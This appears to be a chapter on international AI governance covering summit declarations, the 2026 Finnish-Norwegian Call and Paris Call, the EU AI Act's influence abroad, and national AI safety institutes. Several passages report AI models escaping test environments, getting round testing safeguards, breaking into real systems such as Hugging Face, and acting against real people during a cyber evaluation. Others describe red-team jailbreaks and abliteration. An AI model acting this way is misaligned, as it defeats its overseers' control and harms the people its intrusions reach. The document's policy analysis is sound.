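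The statement contained very little about frontier models and no shared thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. Macron's approach had some merit, since Bletchley's critics had asked for this wider agenda and many more governments signed. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects with an initial $400 million. But it did not finish the work on severe risks that ministers had begun in Seoul, and no other body had clear responsibility for finishing it.

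### New Delhi, 2026: almost everybody signs

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Modi's government chose development as the theme, including who would get access to computing power, skills and useful applications, and in which languages. When it published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China and Britain.

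Although the United States signed the declaration, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country still totally rejected global governance of AI. He could sign because the declaration consisted of voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of successful uses. Companies separately made voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test them better in more languages.

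On catastrophic risk, this was a decline. But for a country with no frontier developer, a model that works badly in its main language is a more immediate problem than one that escapes its developer's control. Many of India's guests would probably have stayed away if it had reused Sunak's agenda.

### A call without a summit: September 2026

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models began with telephone diplomacy. On 16 September 2026, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI before the UN General Assembly. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned the week before about the speed of AI development. Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

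Five days later Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call. The Dutch publication described earlier was of the same text, so Norway and Finland should get the credit for starting it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has the full wording and the names. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They then made requests of three groups.

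They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and evaluation it can trust. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

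The word "mandatory" is stronger than anything in the four summit declarations, but it appears in the request to companies, which weakens it because a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. None of the leaders promised to pass a law requiring the tests, offered money, set a deadline or fixed a date for a meeting. The Call is best understood as a petition by leaders who have the power to meet some of its requests in their own countries.

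The boldest part is the proposed institution, which would revive the idea of thresholds from Seoul because it could call states together when a model crossed one. But the leaders asked UN members only to explore the idea and did not suggest what states should do once they had met. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw in response to AI, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Støre stressed the technology's economic value but said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people stay in control.

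Counts of signatories vary, mostly because the list stayed open. At the launch on 21 September, the Finnish list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 2 November, about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

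Støre and Stubb recruited signatories from well beyond the usual European countries. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign, perhaps partly because the text includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. For Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, the foreign minister signed instead of the head of state or government.

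The missing countries mattered more than the number of signatories. Neither the United States nor China had signed, so the Call covered almost none of the companies at the frontier. France's absence was conspicuous enough that Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned it in a headline.

### The Paris Call: November 2026

Seven weeks later, France was the convener again. On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

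*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants. Although Bessent took part, the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The official lists differ. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, including Bengio's research organisation LawZero. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).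 It omitted the tenth company on the Canadian list, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.

Even the wording varied slightly. The participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The versions published by the Dutch government and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list "verification", but the Canadian version does not. The difference is notable because verification is what governments find hardest to accept in most arms agreements, though Ottawa may simply have posted an earlier draft.

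The main diplomatic gain is the signatures of France, Britain and Japan, which had stayed out of the September call. But Germany, Spain, Singapore, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the European Commission had signed in September and were not on the Dutch list in November. That list was still open, and a meeting for leaders and chief executives may have left out governments that would have signed.

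#### What the signatories promised

The commitments fall under three headings.

**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control. The signatories will publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. They think the existing network of AI safety institutes could help make results comparable.

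**Responsibility.** The signatories will ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and install mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should specify who is accountable for large-scale damage.

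Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and other signs of danger. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

The shutdown promise goes further than most earlier texts because it applies before release. A model that a company uses only internally can still cause harm, for instance by helping to build its successor or by breaking into other systems. The promise is limited by the phrase "within their control", because a company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people are running. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they make no specific promise to prevent it. This is unsurprising, since several signatories publish open-weight models.

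#### Does it lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that it does, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. The wording mostly supports this criticism. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits evaluators on its own terms could keep this promise without changing anything. On incident reporting, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which commits them only to discussion.

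The promise of strict compliance means little if a national authority recognises only voluntary standards, because companies then have very little to comply with. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the US federal government has ruled out mandatory licensing.

The Paris Call is weaker than the September text on that text's two largest demands. It replaces mandatory testing before release with support for evaluation where appropriate, and it does not propose an international institution. In exchange, Macron got the signatures of two of the three leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the September call was addressed to companies that had not signed it. Critics can now hold those two companies to their own promises, but they cannot do the same with Google and Meta, which did not sign.

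### What changed from host to host

| Text | Governments that signed | US | China | What it contains on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Recognition of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | A plan to propose shared risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies | No | Yes | Very little |
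| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international bodies | Yes | Yes | Voluntary projects, mostly on other subjects |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No | No | Requests for mandatory testing and an international institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine countries on 10 November | No | No | Shared evaluation, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms |

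About as many governments took part at Seoul as at Bletchley, and the Seoul text was more specific about frontier risk. At the next two summits participation grew and the wording on frontier risk weakened, but both trends reversed in the autumn of 2026. The United States and China have signed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and neither text placed a definite duty on frontier developers. Weak wording does not guarantee wide participation, however. The Paris statement of 2025 placed almost no demands on frontier developers, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it, because governments also use their signatures to show what kind of technology policy they favour.

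Hosts explain only part of the change, because a convener can choose the topic but guests come only if they already think it is worth discussing. Macron chaired the summit that dropped the word "safety" and, 21 months later, the meeting that put it back in the title. In between, AI systems had escaped test environments and broken into real computers, and senior people in the industry had begun to sound alarmed. Støre and Stubb did not cause this alarm, but they were quick to make use of it.

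The preamble to the Paris Call suggests which earlier efforts its drafters valued. It credits the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments from Seoul, the G7 meeting at Évian, a Security Council meeting on 23 September and the Finnish-Norwegian call. It does not mention the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi Declaration or even France's own statement of 2025.

### Do summits produce anything except words?

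The best evidence that summits change what companies do comes from Seoul, because the commitments companies made there had a deadline. By the end of 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so 12 of the 20 signatories had done what they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit, as had Google DeepMind, by a few days. The other nine published for the first time after Seoul.

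The timing also suggests that the deadline had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It would be an odd coincidence for so many companies to finish in the same few weeks, though some might have published frameworks anyway, because investors and customers were also asking about safety.

The other eight signatories included Mistral and all three Chinese companies. No government penalised them. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it released in August 2025.

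Publishing a policy is also much easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had published details of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests only weeks after releasing the model in March. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

Companies can rewrite their policies as well. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company reasoned that it made little sense to hold back alone while competitors pushed ahead. This is the same free-rider problem as in the ten-state example. A summit could in principle solve it by getting all the companies to accept the same limit, but at Seoul each company was free to set its own.

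There is little data on whether companies keep such promises. The most careful study covers a different set, the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good security that they don't describe in public, so the scores probably understate actual compliance. They still suggest that companies tend to neglect promises that outsiders can't easily check.

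Governments have kept their own promises less reliably than companies have. Ministers were due to bring shared thresholds to France in 2025 but did not, and the Paris Call still has none. The exceptions, such as the safety institutes and the scientific report, are tasks that governments gave to a particular organisation with staff and a budget, which could continue the work after the host lost interest.

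By that standard, the Paris Call is promising in places and badly designed in others. Outsiders will be able to check whether the public repository exists, whether evaluation results appear in a standard format and whether governments have opened channels for whistleblowers, but not whether a shutdown mechanism works, unless a company lets them test it. The signatories set no date for any of these measures, even though the deadline was what worked in Seoul.

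Some follow-up began at once. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to work more closely on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

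Britain has the more ambitious plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and after the Paris meeting Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that London would take international AI norms to the group in 2027. The United States, China and India, the three large absentees from the Paris Call, all belong to the G20. But the group works by consensus, so any of them could block a British draft. Burnham may have to choose between a declaration that all of them will sign and a stronger one for whoever is willing, as Sunak did when he held a second meeting without China.

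## Leading by regulation: the European Union's AI Act abroad

The European Union can impose binding rules on AI companies, whereas the hosts of AI summits could only ask them for promises. It has this power because it controls access to a market of about 450 million people and can set conditions for selling there without any other state's consent. Its AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to lead on AI through domestic law. The Act's reach beyond Europe depends largely on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad because firms or governments find it worthwhile to follow them.

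Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and distinguished two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide although other countries do not require it. Apple, for example, switched its new iPhones to USB-C everywhere in 2023, after the EU passed a law requiring a common charger. In the de jure form, other governments put similar rules into their own law, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection act modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

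### What the Act requires, and when

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applications. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other uses carry no new obligations.

The Council and Parliament added a separate chapter to the Commission's proposal to cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains.

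| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; notices on chatbots and labels on deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
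| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The Commission proposed the two delays in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The package also added the December 2026 ban, removed an overlap with machinery safety rules and eased some duties for smaller organisations.

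The main practical reason for the delays was a shortage of technical standards, which tell a company in detail how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

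EU lawmakers did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Frontier developers are therefore already subject to enforcement, while a company that sells recruitment software has another year to prepare for the high-risk rules.

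### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford thought that EU rules would spread through the market only if five conditions held. *The "Brussels Mirage" under the EU's Digital Sovereignty Strategy* (Yu and Shu, 2026) lists them as a large internal market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets of regulation that cannot easily move away, and products that a firm cannot cheaply vary between markets.

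Europe's market is large enough that most AI companies want to sell there, but they can hold back particular products. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

The EU's capacity to regulate AI is uneven. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market supervision. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) takes this as a sign that enforcement of the high-risk rules will vary from country to country. The AI Office has stronger powers but depends on what developers tell it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when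 to stop testing. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would give the Office better access but would not settle those questions.

A regulation must be stricter than a foreign firm's home law to change what the firm does. The AI Act easily meets this condition for American firms, since the United States has no comparable federal law.

Bradford's fourth condition distinguishes consumer markets from targets such as capital, which can move to a country with lighter rules. European consumers stay where they are, and the Act applies to foreign companies that supply AI to Europe or whose systems produce output that organisations there use. A developer that wants European customers therefore cannot escape the Act by moving its training to Texas. But the Act may not cover a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratories, even though such a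 model can be dangerous.

The fifth condition is the most doubtful for AI. A firm may be unable to divide its business for legal reasons, as when a merger must go ahead everywhere or nowhere, or for technical reasons, as when it cannot separate European data from the rest. It may also find that two versions cost more than one, and for software the extra cost varies enormously.

### One version or two

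Suppose a firm sells an AI product around the world. If it sells the EU-compliant version everywhere, it will lose €30 million in sales outside Europe, where some customers prefer the product without the restrictions. Keeping a second version for those customers would cost €50 million. The firm therefore complies worldwide and saves €20 million.

Now suppose the law is just as strict, but the software can detect where a user is and switch features on or off, at a cost of only €10 million. The firm complies only in Europe, again saving €20 million, and customers elsewhere notice no change.

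The firm will leave Europe if it expects to earn less there than its cheapest way of complying would cost, which is why Bradford's first condition is market size.

A de jure Brussels effect in enough countries can also produce a de facto one in the rest. Suppose the firm has the €10 million switch, but countries responsible for more than two-thirds of the lost sales adopt the same rule. The firm will lose those sales whatever it does, and the switch would save it less than €10 million in the remaining countries. Complying everywhere would then be cheaper than using the switch.

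It is usually easy for a company to change how it presents AI to users only where the law requires it. A chatbot can show users in Madrid a notice that it is not human and leave it out in Manila, much as websites show cookie banners only in some regions. Hidden marks in AI-made pictures are harder to limit to one region, because a picture made in Manila may end up in Madrid.

Developers have much less room to train and test a model separately for different markets. To train differently for Europe, a developer would have to split the product early and maintain two sets of technology, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call "early forking". Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so few companies would do it twice to comply with one regulator's rules. The result of testing whether a model can carry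 out a cyberattack also doesn't depend on where its users live.

Companies cannot easily split their risk management by region either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks each developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers should do this. It would make little sense for one manager to own a model's risk in Europe while a colleague could ignore the same risk in America.

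Even so, duties on training and testing do not always protect people outside Europe. A developer can release a model in the United States first and complete the European requirements later. If a test finds a danger, the developer might add a filter that runs only for European accounts. A regulator in Brazil learns nothing from documents that the AI Office receives in confidence. Protections that a developer trains into the model, or builds into the security of its laboratories, are the most likely to reach everyone.

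### What two researchers expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and while the AI Act was still a proposal. They expected parts of the law to have both kinds of Brussels effect. They focused mostly on high-risk products, the main target of the Commission's proposal and an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

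"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" predicted that multinational makers of medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology would probably sell EU-compliant versions abroad. It expected this to happen less in credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. Nobody can test these predictions properly before December 2027, because the relevant rules do not yet apply.

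They were more tentative about general-purpose models. The proposal had no rules for such models yet, but they thought that lawmakers might add some and that developers might want any product built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. Lawmakers have since added rules, which are now the part of the Act most likely to have influence abroad.

Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted that the United States would not adopt stricter legislation than the EU. This has held at the federal level. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House on a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. California did pass a law on frontier AI in 2025, and Siegmann and Anderljung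 had allowed that Californian rules might influence the rest of the country.

They thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU's AI rules, because it had copied other EU laws, but noted that China had already begun writing its own. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force.

### Who signed the code of practice

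The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and following it is one way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet those duties.

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the beginning of August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, calling the code overregulation, but it must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

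Signing the code brings only a modest legal benefit. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the code is not such a standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

The code has probably affected what some companies do outside Europe, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. But OpenAI and several other signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed, some of them because of the summit in Seoul. The EU added a regulator and the threat of a fine to such frameworks.

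The AI Office has begun to use its position. By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the questions lead OpenAI to contain its models better, people everywhere will be safer.

The same episode shows how late the AI Office can be to learn of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

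### What other legislatures borrowed

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk category. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and requires large foreign firms to appoint a local representative. Unlike the EU's law, it bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government promised companies at least a year without fines.

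The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 is much closer to the European model. It would ban uses with "excessive" risk, put extra duties on high-risk ones and allow fines of up to 50 million reais. The vote sent the bill to the lower house and did not make it law.

Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. The law combines this European approach to regulating risk with state support for the country's AI industry.

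Some countries have not adopted laws like the AI Act. Canada's AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued (Faveri, Shank et al., *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI, while Singapore and India have relied mostly on non-binding guidance for companies.

Laws that resemble the AI Act were not necessarily copied from it, since South Korean legislators were drafting AI bills before the EU finished its own. But the pattern fits a limited de jure Brussels effect, because several governments adopted the idea of sorting AI by risk, while fewer adopted the bans or the large fines. Without large fines, a law gives multinational companies much less reason to comply by redesigning a product, and a maximum penalty of $20,000 gives them little.

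### Pressure from Washington and from European industry

Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

The omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, where European industry had been lobbying hard. Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and Siemens Energy were among those asking for a pause in July 2025, and the standards were late in any case. The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, although those duties fall mainly on American companies and Washington had objected to the code that explains them. This suggests that American pressure did not produce the delays, though American threats may have made the Commission more receptive to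 European industry's complaints.

The pressure did more to limit what the EU could achieve by diplomacy. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the EU had failed to persuade Trump to support a global AI pact and renewed its efforts after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but warned that it would take time.

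### Does a softer law have less influence?

A government thinking of copying the EU's high-risk rules will want to know whether they work. The EU will have no experience applying them until December 2027, and their postponement to that date suggests that they were hard to put into practice. By then, South Korea will have had almost two years of experience with its own law. Companies also have little reason to change their products worldwide for a European rule whose start date has already moved once.

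But a milder rule can spread further than a strict one. In the example, the firm with the €10 million switch complied only in Europe because complying elsewhere would have cost it €30 million in sales. If the EU relaxed the rule until that cost fell to €8 million, the firm would comply worldwide. Its foreign customers would get some protection instead of none, though perhaps not much.

The omnibus mostly postponed the high-risk rules and did little to relax them. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. If she is right, the EU has accepted the disadvantages of delay without making the Act easier for other countries to adopt.

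So far the damage to the EU's influence seems largely confined to the high-risk rules. It would be much worse if the AI Office decided not to use its powers over frontier developers, because foreign governments can judge the EU by how it treats OpenAI or Google. The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have urged EU leaders to enforce the rules for frontier developers in full. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves.

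EU leaders had other priorities when they held their first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said beforehand that he wanted to discuss competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation (*EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, The Brussels Times, 2026). He invited two speakers: Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI.

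The summit's results mainly concerned money. Von der Leyen expected to raise around €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, and thought Europe's wider technological ambitions would need at least €500 billion. Costa stressed supervision and international governance but said the EU would return to the issue in February 2027, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, writes that member states were still arguing over how to pay for the gigafactories in the next long-term budget.

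### A Brussels mirage?

Some scholars think the EU never had the influence it expected. In June 2025, Anna-Julia Saiger called the Act's supposed reach a "Brussels mirage". According to Yu and Shu, she argued that the Act is mostly symbolic and that governments from Japan to Australia prefer lighter rules of their own. She also thought that because the Act relies on technical standards, countries with stronger AI industries can shape European rules, the opposite of what the EU intended.

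Yu and Shu go further and blame Europe's weakness in technology. They report that American companies released about 73% of the leading large models in 2025 and Chinese companies 15%, while European firms had less than 5% of the cloud market. They also criticise the EU for leaving hard questions to private standards bodies. The committee responsible has more than 300 experts, but membership fees keep out many consumer and human rights groups. Knowing how to stop a machine from injuring a worker gives engineers no special authority to decide how much privacy the worker should give up for that protection.

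Yu and Shu write partly to advise China, which promotes its own approach to AI governance, so they have some reason to find fault with the European one, but their evidence still deserves an answer.

None of the five conditions in Bradford's theory requires a country to make the product it regulates. Europe had few large internet companies when the GDPR spread, but American firms still changed their practices because they wanted European customers. Similarly, producing a small share of the world's AI models does not prevent the EU from setting terms for the companies that build them.

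The sceptics also reached their conclusions early. Saiger wrote more than a year before the AI Office could fine a developer, and Yu and Shu's article appeared two months before. Their case is stronger for governments, few of which have copied the whole Act. But Siegmann and Anderljung predicted only that parts of it would spread, and the signatures on the code of practice are at least consistent with that. A clearer test would be whether a developer ordered by the AI Office to change a frontier model makes the same change for its American customers.

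Technology matters more for AI than it did for privacy, in a way that Bradford's conditions do not cover. The Commission's most severe sanction is to remove a model from the European market. If no European company offers anything as good, removal also hurts the hospitals, banks and laboratories that rely on the model, and its developer knows this. A fine would leave the model available to them, but a very rich company may prefer paying to complying. Spending on European models and data centres could therefore make the AI Office's threats more believable, if the results are good enough for customers to switch to.

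## Leading by building an institution others copy: AI safety institutes

A country without a market as large as the EU's can still influence how others govern AI if it has expertise they need. A government can't make a developer fix a dangerous model until someone discovers the danger, and in 2023 most of the people able to do that worked for the developers. Britain hired some of them for a public testing body, and about ten other governments have since set up similar bodies.

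Such a body leads abroad when testers elsewhere use its methods, or when another government copies the institution itself.

### The British original

The idea came from a meeting in Downing Street in 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak there that AI was improving faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute at Bletchley Park that November, and it would do the testing that seven leading developers had agreed to there, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

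The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says its budget is £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power and can award more than £15 million in research grants. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000, and some turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there.

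Much of the testing consists of trying to make models misbehave. In spring 2026, a "red team" playing the attacker took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. Testers report the weaknesses they find to the company, which tries to fix them. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, but these are getting harder to find. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

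British law gives the institute no power to require anything of a company, whether that is handing over a model, delaying a release or making a repair. The New York Times found that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, though the institute claims privileged access to developers' methods. Companies may well describe their safety practices while keeping the training details secret. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) set out the technical practices the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped the practices could later inform formal standards.

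Voluntary access has still been valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement, which gave other governments an assessment that did not come from Anthropic.

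Such tests can do harm. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By the start of October it could resume most of its evaluations (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A government that copies the tests will need the same precautions, even with a much smaller staff.

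### How close are the copies?

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute a day before the British one was announced, so it was not really a copy. It also had a different job. CSIS describes the American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a means of turning an existing framework for managing AI risk into guidance for federal agencies, while the British one was supposed to advance research and share the results worldwide. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

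Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had all set up institutes within about two years of the Bletchley summit. The legal scholar Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, considered Britain's the only well-resourced one. Canada, for example, gave its institute C$50 million over five years, so its annual budget is less than a tenth of Britain's. France's institute coordinates the work of existing public bodies, and India's spreads its work among universities and other research centres. The EU gave the job to its AI Office, which, unlike the British institute, can fine companies.

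Australia is the clearest case of direct influence. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, went there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the institute had become a template. The Trump administration may have borrowed from the institute too. In May 2026 it was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach, and Trump's June order also relies on voluntary access.

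Other governments have mostly copied the idea of having their own testers. Few have matched the funding, and none outside the United States has had the same access to American models.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, resembles the British institute least. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Much of its work has been representing China in discussions abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association itself is not a government laboratory with a large testing staff. A foreign institute that wants to compare results with China can therefore talk to the association, but it might have to deal with several laboratories to get any data.

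### What the new names changed

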